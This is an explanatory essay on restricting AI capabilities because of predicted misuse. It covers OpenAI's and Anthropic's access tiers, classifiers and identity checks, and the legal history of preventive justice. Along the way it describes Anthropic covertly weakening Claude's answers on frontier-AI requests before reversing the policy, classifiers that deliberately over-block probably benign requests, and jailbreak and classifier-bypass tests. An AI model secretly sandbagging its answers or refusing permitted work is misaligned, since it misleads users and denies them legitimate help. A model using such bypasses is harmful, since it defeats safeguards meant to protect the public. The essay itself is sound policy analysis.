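# Restricting access to AI capabilities because of predicted misuse rather than proven harm: when is it legitimate?

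## What does it mean to restrict AI because of predicted misuse?

The strongest AI models mostly run on servers that their developers or a cloud company control. Users send requests over the internet without holding a copy of the model, so whoever runs the servers can decide who may use it and for what. AI companies now use that power to keep some capabilities, such as writing attacks on software or helping with biological weapons, away from people who might do harm with them. Governments have started to order similar restrictions.

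Gating means making access to an AI capability depend on a condition, such as a verified identity, an approved purpose or a permitted kind of request. The usual reason for gating is predicted misuse, which is a judgement, made before any harm occurs, that a person, request, group or capability is likely enough to lead to harm. Proven harm is damage that has already occurred and been traced to a use of the capability. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as using AI deliberately to cause harm. Harm that results from an accident or from incompetence therefore falls outside the definition, and the paper concedes that people will disagree about what counts as harmful.

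People denied access to an AI capability because of predicted misuse have typically done nothing wrong. Law and philosophy have long dealt with this problem under the name of preventive justice, which concerns when an authority may coerce or restrict people to prevent future wrongs rather than respond to past ones.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version to the public. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained the decision by listing ways the company imagined people could misuse the full model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others, posting abuse in bulk, and sending spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision". It accepted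 that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped mainly to give the field time for discussion.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 gradually, so that people could study the effects of each model before the next came out. It called this staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence: 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion after a nine-month delay.

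Before the end of February, the digital-rights group EFF objected to how OpenAI had handled the decision, but left open whether withholding the model was correct. It complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, and had made the decision alone when it called for wider agreement among independent researchers.

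Staged release was also technically weak because nobody can recall a published model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that releasing software piece by piece cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because a recipient knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had inadvertently shown this when they published the chatbot DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

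Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. The developer can then vet users, prohibit some uses, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way. It ran the model on its own machines for approved users, and sorted uses into generally safe ones (extracting keywords from a passage), forbidden ones (spam) and ones it judged case by case (writing social media posts). The release of its predecessor, GPT-2, was not structured access, because OpenAI could not control copies once people had downloaded them.

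Gating depends on the developer controlling who can run the model. Developers can't gate an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from such models for a few hundred dollars of computing.

### Identity checks, tiers and withholding

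Gating has three main instruments. One is the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a duty or policy under which a provider verifies who its customers are and assesses their risk. The idea comes from banking. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, US law requires banks to run a customer identification programme, assess risk, scrutinise risky customers more closely, find out who really owns a corporate client, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity to the government. They proposed similar duties for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train the largest models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your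 Customer" Requirements* (2024). The policy database AGORA lists the rule as not enacted.

AI providers often check ordinary account holders less thoroughly than banks check their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models already in service, distinguishes "authenticated account identity" from full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A provider that only authenticates accounts can link a request to an account, but it may not have assessed whether the account's owner is a risk.

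Tiered access gives users different levels of capability depending on how thoroughly a provider has vetted them. Toh and Jain propose a bounded tier for learning, open even to anonymous users; a tier for research and development, where identity checks tighten as capability rises; and a frontier tier for vetted organisations with approved purposes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI in cybersecurity, proposes levels running from "Promote Access" through "Manage Access" to "Deny by Default", all meant to get tools to defenders before attackers have them. Tiered access can therefore be used to give a chosen group early access as well as to exclude people.

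Capability withholding means not releasing a model or function to the general public. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, and in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws. A few selected partners usually still get access. *Asymmetry by Design* also describes a variant in which no outsider has access to the model and its owner runs security tests for others as a service.

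### One tester and four predictions

Suppose a freelance security tester who lives outside the United States wants a model that finds software flaws. Companies pay her when she reports a flaw in their products before a criminal exploits it. Finding flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, because the search looks much the same whether the searcher means to repair the flaw or exploit it. *Asymmetry by Design* estimates that potentially tens of thousands of skilled independent researchers and academics do this kind of work.

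She asks for access and a provider refuses. What has the provider predicted?

A company may restrict a model because it predicts that the model's capabilities are too dangerous for general release, whoever asks for access. Many companies have written such judgements into policy in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. A company that refuses the tester for this reason is not judging her, so no fact about her would show that the refusal was wrong.

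The prediction may be about a single request. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges risky, but the user can still send other messages. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. A criminal and a hired professional would type the same sentence, and most of the facts that distinguish them aren't in it.

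A prediction about the person draws on those outside facts. A provider can compare her name with lists of known scammers, or notice that her account keeps producing suspicious output. It can also treat a missing credential as a warning sign, which is how a freelancer is most likely to be flagged. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI and found that eight or nine had no clear public route for someone without an institution to use it. That count includes ambiguous cases, and these were research programmes rather than security ones, but both kinds tend to let an employer vouch for the individual.

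Finally, the provider's prediction may be about a group the tester belongs to. Egan and Heim's possible markers of a high-risk customer include internet addresses in a "country of concern" and directors currently affiliated with research institutions there. According to the law firm Pillsbury, US conditions on exports of advanced chips call for identifying remote users located in a list of countries that includes China, Iran and Russia. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was broader and covered foreign nationals as such. The tester can reword a request or send in references, but she can do very little about her nationality.

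Real systems combine these predictions. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers block requests for working attack code by default but allow them from researchers who pass an identity check and accept closer logging. A favourable judgement about the researcher then overrides an unfavourable one about the request.

### Who makes the prediction

Developers most often decide whether to restrict access. A developer knows its model best and can act within hours, but it also sells the model and assesses its own work. Cloud providers are the next most common decision-makers, because many customers reach a model through Amazon's or Google's platform rather than its developer. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's cloud has a standard tier of abuse monitoring and a separate tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos, in dual-use contexts. Customers there must follow both the platform's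 rules and the developer's.

Governments restrict access by statute, export control or direct order. Toh and Jain consider statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. They say company self-assessment is faster but unverified, and would prefer that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers. A government's decision normally reaches users through a company, so a user who sees an error message may be unable to tell whether the government or the company made the decision.

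### From speculation to proven harm

Predictions also differ in how much evidence supports them, and they can be placed on a four-point scale. The lowest point is speculation, a plausible account of what someone might do, such as OpenAI's list of February 2019.

Demonstrated capability ranks above it, where someone has shown under controlled conditions that the model can do the dangerous thing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one design in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and assessors measure how much the model raises the success rate. Anderljung and Hazell recount a cruder demonstration from 2021, in which two researchers reversed the setting that made a drug-discovery program avoid toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, the program had listed more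 than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons.

Attempted misuse means that someone outside the laboratory has tried to misuse the AI. Discussing misuse does not count as an attempt. Solaiman and colleagues found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but those people showed little technical understanding. Proven harm, the highest level, requires both that damage occurred and that it was traced to the AI.

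When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, the model had been shown capable of misuse but had led to no known harm. OpenAI reported that outside experts had tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a less clear case that year, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The deception worked, as officials took the comments seriously until the student owned up, but it is hard to say what damage it did.

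An absence of proven harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because misuse can go undetected. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that state-backed groups are hard to observe. But this argument has to have limits, because anyone who treats every lack of evidence as a sign of hidden misuse can justify any restriction.

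Developers sometimes restrict a model before anyone has demonstrated that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company's policy requires such protections whenever it cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Although the evidence was thin, the restriction was narrow. Classifiers blocked a small class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some harmless requests by mistake, and the rest of the model's capabilities remained available to the public.

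### Acting before the fact and after it

The alternative to restricting access is to allow it and respond to what people do. A provider can ban an account that breaks its rules, courts can make someone pay for damage, and prosecutors can bring charges. The law can also hold liable whoever made the wrong possible. For example, US law limits what cardholders owe when someone misuses their credit card, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

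Authorities can respond to misuse after it occurs without waiting for someone to be harmed. As Anderljung and Hazell observe, an incompetent assassin is still guilty of attempted murder. But a ban for a violation is based on something a user did, which she can admit, explain or deny, whereas refusing her access in advance is based on something she might do.

Anderljung and Hazell think later interventions are usually better targeted, because more is known by then, and they note that law enforcement mostly works this way. Nearly every attempt to block bad uses of AI also blocks some good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and this problem tends to be worse the earlier the intervention comes. They still favour restricting capabilities where the possible harm is very large, where later interventions would do little, or where the restriction can be narrow. Societies already restrict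 the ingredients of chemical weapons. Punishing an attacker afterwards does little for the victims, and courts may be unable to reach an attacker backed by a state.

### Effective, lawful, legitimate

Arguments about restricting access to AI often go wrong by treating three questions as one. One is the factual question of whether a restriction reduces harm. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that limiting a single model may achieve little against cyberattacks, since the threat also depends on widely available methods for coordinating and improving AI systems. *Asymmetry by Design* adds that adversaries can use open models just behind the frontier, steal better ones or build their own. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a barrier still reduces the number of people able to do harm, even if determined attackers get around it. Both points can be true, and how much a restriction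 helps will depend on whether the attacker is an amateur or an intelligence service.

Whether a restriction is lawful depends on the legal powers and duties of whoever imposes it. A ministry needs legal authority for its orders, while a company can often turn a customer away without breaking any law.

A restriction is legitimate if whoever imposes it has the standing to do so and can justify it, with reasons and a fair procedure, to the people it binds. EFF's 2019 complaint was about legitimacy in this sense. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) objects partly on the same grounds to government restriction "by unexplained administrative letter", which it says punishes allies indiscriminately. Shevlane accepts that structured access gives developers power, but denies that open release would transfer that power to the public. Under open release, users can do as they like with the model but have no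 say over what others do with it. In Shevlane's view, sharing the power requires institutions that set rules for access.

For the tester, the three answers can easily differ. A nationality rule might stop some real attackers and be within the government's powers, but leave her with no reason for her exclusion and no one to ask for one. A developer might listen to her courteously and give her full reasons for a filter that any competent criminal can evade.

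## How do AI companies decide who gets which capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic would treat the freelance tester differently. OpenAI lets her prove who she is and apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic chose which organisations could use its best hacking model, and later offered everyone else the same kind of model behind strict filters. Both companies also screen requests automatically.

### Applying to OpenAI

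In April 2025, before it had a programme for security work, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations using its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reported that an organisation had to supply a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the checks because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Requirements like these slow down a banned developer who wants to come back under another company's name.

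In February 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that would give stronger security capabilities to people it had reason to trust. Finding security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so restrictions had hindered honest security work. OpenAI hoped that knowing more about who its users were would help it tell the two groups apart.

By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it had added more tiers. The programme is now called Daybreak, a name OpenAI also uses for its wider set of security products.

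If the tester applies today, she must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, she must then turn on stricter login protection and register a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential and doesn't allow it to be copied. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. OpenAI originally said this requirement would take effect on 1 September 2026, but later gave existing members until 1 October.

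Only then can she start the identity check, which runs through an outside company called Persona. It includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other "trust signals" such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The ID connects the account to a real person. The key makes it likely that the same person is logging in later, because a criminal can't get in with only a vetted user's password.

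Even after an applicant passes the ID check, OpenAI may ask about their organisation, its security abilities and the defensive work they plan to do. According to its current guide to Daybreak, OpenAI weighs identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The guide adds that "approval is not automatic" and that signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

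To apply, a company fills in a form about itself, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned uses. Someone authorised to sign declares that the answers are accurate, promises to report any changes, and goes through a government ID check. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, only the company's own staff may use the access, and only for defensive and authorised work. The company must cover OpenAI's costs if a use that breaks the terms leads to third-party claims. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion".

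These terms don't fully match what OpenAI said it was trying to do. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Holding a valid passport is an objective criterion, but whether the tester would strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is a matter of opinion, and the guide gives no threshold for it.

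The passport also reveals little about what she intends to do, so a criminal with genuine papers could pass that part of the check. Identity verification mostly makes misuse riskier for the person doing it, because OpenAI would know whom to ban or report. OpenAI concedes in the application form that these measures can't prevent all misuse, but it expects them to reduce the risk substantially alongside its other safeguards.

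### What approval unlocks

Daybreak has two tiers above ordinary access. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Red is for advanced testing, including writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which predates the Blue and Red names, illustrates the levels with a request for code demonstrating a publicly known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. An ordinary user would get a notice flagging the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or an offer of something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and working attack code, but it would not attack a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built a tool for attacking one.

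The tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August 2026 test of how often the company's models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

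OpenAI uses automated filters outside the model to block some requests and trains the model itself to refuse others. Blue makes so little difference on this test because it removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left its training unchanged, whereas Red gives access to a model with different training. The test consisted of the most sensitive kinds of request, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defensive work. But professional testers often have to prove that someone could exploit the flaws they find.

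In August, OpenAI described its Blue and Red access tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. Its current guide reserves Red for approved businesses and enterprises, so an individual cannot apply for it, although some have it "as an exception". Blue also covers less than it did. It reduces refusals for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Even organisations with Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

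OpenAI has also temporarily held back a whole model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company delayed Astra in August because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI based its prediction on the model rather than on particular users, so the delay applied to every customer. It has since released Astra with standard safeguards, and the question now is who should have it with fewer filters.

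### What a refused user learns

Automated screening makes most of the decisions for people without special access. All three models in the GPT-5.6 family use a fast classifier that scans every conversation for material on biological, chemical or cyber attacks. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the two larger models add a second classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this classifier detects a possible problem, it pauses the answer, and a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. A user's behaviour can also trigger an automated review of her other conversations, and sometimes a review by a person, who may recommend suspending her.

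OpenAI usually tells a user when it blocks a security request. The notice in its React example suggested rephrasing the request or applying for trusted access. Software that sends requests through the API may receive an error code instead. OpenAI can still refuse requests from approved users, because Daybreak reduces the safeguards without removing them all.

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision to reject an application or give details of the checks behind it. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user on OpenAI's forum described completing Persona's check on a new account and then reading: "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." An applicant can't tell from this message which problem occurred. They could retake a blurred photograph, but if OpenAI considered them too risky, they would need to know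 why. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI has admitted that a technical fault in verification led it to remove access from some Blue users, who then had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

### Anthropic's chosen partners

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026, it wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). It gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

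OpenAI presented its approach as the more open one. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But OpenAI initially limited its most permissive model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

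Anthropic was therefore choosing mainly by how much good the access would do. It may have left out an organisation because fewer people depend on its software, not because it distrusted the organisation. That reason is easier to defend than calling the organisation dangerous, but it excludes many harmless people. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, and its roughly 200 partners were well under one per cent of that number.

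In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The company had doubled the staff working on them in the previous month, and it later reported that US government testers considered them extraordinarily strong. Still, public access depended on Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards, and customers and rivals had to trust its judgment about the timing.

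### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A partner could therefore have fewer restrictions in one field while facing the ordinary ones in another.

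Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers covering three areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover exploits and other offensive tasks, such as moving from one machine to the next inside a network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** At launch Anthropic blocked most requests in these fields, because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow list of weapons topics was enough. It revised this filter in August.
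- **Distillation.** This means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, which might then reach the public without safeguards.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a message explaining the switch. This fallback limits the user less than a refusal would, since Opus 4.8 can still help with many tasks. Anthropic said that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. However, someone who needs Fable 5's strength in finding software flaws won't get it from the older model.

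The classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

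Partly for this reason, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block more than they need to. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts security requests by how dangerous they look. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could well be defensive. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. The classifiers block all three kinds and let through only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

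The margin catches some harmful requests that a more exact filter would miss. It also means that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers will probably reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic said this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Much weaker models could do the same. The report nonetheless led to a US export-control order against both models, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also wrongly flagged more harmless requests as dangerous during routine coding and debugging.

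When a user's request falls in the margin, Anthropic blocks it even though it believes the request is probably harmless. The user can't show that the company has misjudged her, because it may well agree with her about her own request. It blocks the request because someone else might send a similar one with worse intentions, or might use the same opening to reach something worse. The block therefore has to be justified by its benefit to other people rather than by anything about her, and it may be justified if the harm is large enough and the fallback is good enough.

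In September Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, following the same pattern. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) added that only certain US organisations could use it at that point. The tester is neither American nor an organisation, so she would have had to use the public version.

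### Keeping records and checking identity

A classifier can miss an attack that someone has split into many innocent-looking requests. To look for such attacks, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It said it would not train models on the data, would log every time a person looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The saved traffic also helps the company find requests it blocked by mistake.

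Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that business customers objected. Many companies want AI providers to store none of their data. In September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls and still lets Anthropic police malicious use. Anthropic expected to introduce it later in the year, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. OpenAI faces a similar conflict. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must first set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

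Anthropic also checks the identity of some ordinary users. It may ask them for verification when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine "platform integrity checks", according to a copy of its policy from April and June 2026 preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Users need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, which OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity. Users who fail can try again or contact Anthropic.

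These checks were far from universal. When the June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic told users whenever its cybersecurity and biology filters switched them to another model, but it decided not to notify them for another category of request. It disclosed this decision in Fable 5's system card, the 319-page safety document released with the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the disclosure.

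When the system detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" without the user knowing. The deliberately weakened answer would look like the model's best effort. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

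Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release on 9 June. Some objected to the secrecy, including Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

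Anthropic changed course the next day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

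A hidden filter does not need a wide safety margin, so it should catch fewer innocent people, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives. But the people a hidden filter does catch are worse off. Without a fallback message, a researcher doesn't know to rephrase her request or use another model, and she may build on the degraded answer or conclude that her idea doesn't work. Anthropic's reasoning would also have justified hiding the cybersecurity and biology filters, where the possible harm is more direct, yet it had chosen to make those visible from the start.

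Under the new policy, users can see when a flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8, and API users get a reason for the refusal. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, because the restriction on AI development work stayed in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the category altogether.

### Cloud providers

Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, offers Daybreak, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI warned in April 2026 that it might limit its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using them and why.

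The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers could have made cloud companies do more of the customer checks themselves, but it has not been adopted, so the checks on Bedrock come from OpenAI's own programme and contracts. Even if adopted, the rule would establish only who a customer is, and someone would still have to decide which capabilities that customer could use.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

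The table sets out the main restrictions at the two companies.

| Restriction | Who decides | Evidence | What a refused user goes without | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard safeguards | Automated filters and the model's own training | Content of the conversation | Help with higher-risk security, biology and chemistry requests | Usually, for security requests, by a notice, refusal or error code |
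| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI, with Persona checking identity | Government ID, trust signals, intended use, risk | Reduced refusals on some models | Told the result, but support staff can't explain the checks |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | The organisation's identity, abilities, planned uses and signed declarations | Specialised security models, and reduced refusals on the newest general models | Approved organisations get a confirmation; individuals can't apply |
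| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | How much damage an attack on the organisation could do, and its own security | Mythos models with cybersecurity safeguards lifted | Partners are told; most outsiders never receive a decision |
| Fable 5's security, biology and distillation filters | Automated classifiers | Content of requests and answers, with a safety margin | Fable 5's own answer; Opus 4.8 replies instead | Yes, every time |
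| Fable 5's filter on AI development work | Automated detection | Content of the request | Full-strength help with building frontier AI | Not at launch; Anthropic announced visible fallback within days |
| Anthropic's identity check | Anthropic, through Persona | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | Certain capabilities | Yes, and she can try again |

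## When may people be restricted before they have done anything wrong?

For centuries before OpenAI and Anthropic began turning users away, magistrates and governments restricted people who had broken no rule. Nearly all the debate about when they may do so concerns the state, which can lock people up. Whether the same limits apply to a company that declines a customer is a separate question.

### Sureties for good behaviour

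The English jurist William Blackstone devoted a chapter to preventing crime in the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769). The main method was the surety. A magistrate who had reason to expect trouble from a man could make him sign a bond acknowledging a debt to the Crown, payable only if he misbehaved. Other people usually had to sign too and risk their own money. If the man could find nobody to sign, the magistrate could jail him.

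Anyone who wanted a surety of the peace against another person had to swear that he feared death, injury or arson at the other's hands, and give a reason such as threats or an ambush. Sureties for good behaviour applied much more broadly. Magistrates could demand them from people of bad reputation, and Blackstone's examples include drunkards, eavesdroppers and those who sleep by day and wake by night. He admitted that this left a great deal to the magistrate's discretion.

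Blackstone set limits on this power. A magistrate who jailed someone for failing to find sureties had to state the cause. Suspicion could justify demanding a bond, but those who signed it lost their money only if the man actually misbehaved, and fresh grounds for suspecting him were not enough.

Blackstone concluded that preventive justice was "preferable in all respects to punishing justice". The University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* quotes this line to distance itself from the view. Blackstone is obviously right about a murder that would certainly have happened, since everyone would rather save the victim than hang the killer. But a magistrate acting on suspicion also restricts people who would have done nothing, and Blackstone leaves them out when he says "in all respects". The surety kept their loss fairly small, because a man who could find people to sign for him stayed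 free and paid nothing as long as he behaved. Preventive detention takes away a person's liberty however well he behaves.

### The trouble with asking whether it is punishment

The US Constitution limits how the government can punish people, with protections that include a jury, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and bans on retroactive criminal laws and on trying someone twice for the same offence. It addresses prevention much less, partly because modern police forces and mental hospitals did not exist when the founders wrote it, according to Steiker's *The Limits of the Preventive State* (1998). A government that wants to confine someone without a criminal trial therefore has a reason to call the confinement preventive.

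When someone challenges a preventive measure, courts tend to ask whether it is "really" punishment. If it is, constitutional protections apply, but if it isn't, judges often conclude too quickly that nothing is wrong with it. Steiker objects to this conclusion because a measure can be objectionable without being a punishment.

Her main example is *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). A Kansas law allowed the state to confine sex offenders indefinitely after their prison sentences ended, if a "mental abnormality" or "personality disorder" made them likely to attack again. Leroy Hendricks had testified that he could not control his urge to molest children when under stress, and that only his death would guarantee he never did it again. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four.

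Both sides focused mostly on whether the confinement was punishment. The majority decided it wasn't, citing features such as strict procedures, separation from ordinary prisoners, and release once the person was no longer dangerous. It didn't say whether a plainly preventive scheme would need any of these features, or how impaired a person has to be. Steiker points out that "abnormality" could cover alcoholics or traumatised soldiers, and that the majority thought other dangerous people were only "perhaps" better left to the criminal law.

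Steiker partly blames the incentives of litigation for this. A detainee who proves that his confinement is punishment wins outright, so his lawyers turn every objection into an argument that it is punishment. In *United States v. Salerno*, ten years before *Hendricks*, the Court upheld the detention of dangerous defendants before trial because it considered the detention regulation rather than punishment. Steiker wants judges to treat such cases as part of the same problem as others that look quite different. In the same term as *Hendricks*, the Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to take drug tests even if nobody suspected them of using drugs.

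Steiker shows that a restriction is not acceptable merely because it is not punishment. She raises the question of where the limits on prevention lie but, as she says, does not try to answer it. Someone could accept her argument and still think light limits are enough. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* (2025), a review of a book by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, expresses doubt that any single legal framework can cover all preventive restrictions and suggests that good faith and common sense are usually enough. *Hendricks* gives reason to doubt that view, because Steiker calls the majority's summary of the Court's earlier cases "somewhat disingenuous" and the judgment left open how ill someone must be before a state may lock him up indefinitely.

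### The duty to protect and the duty of justice

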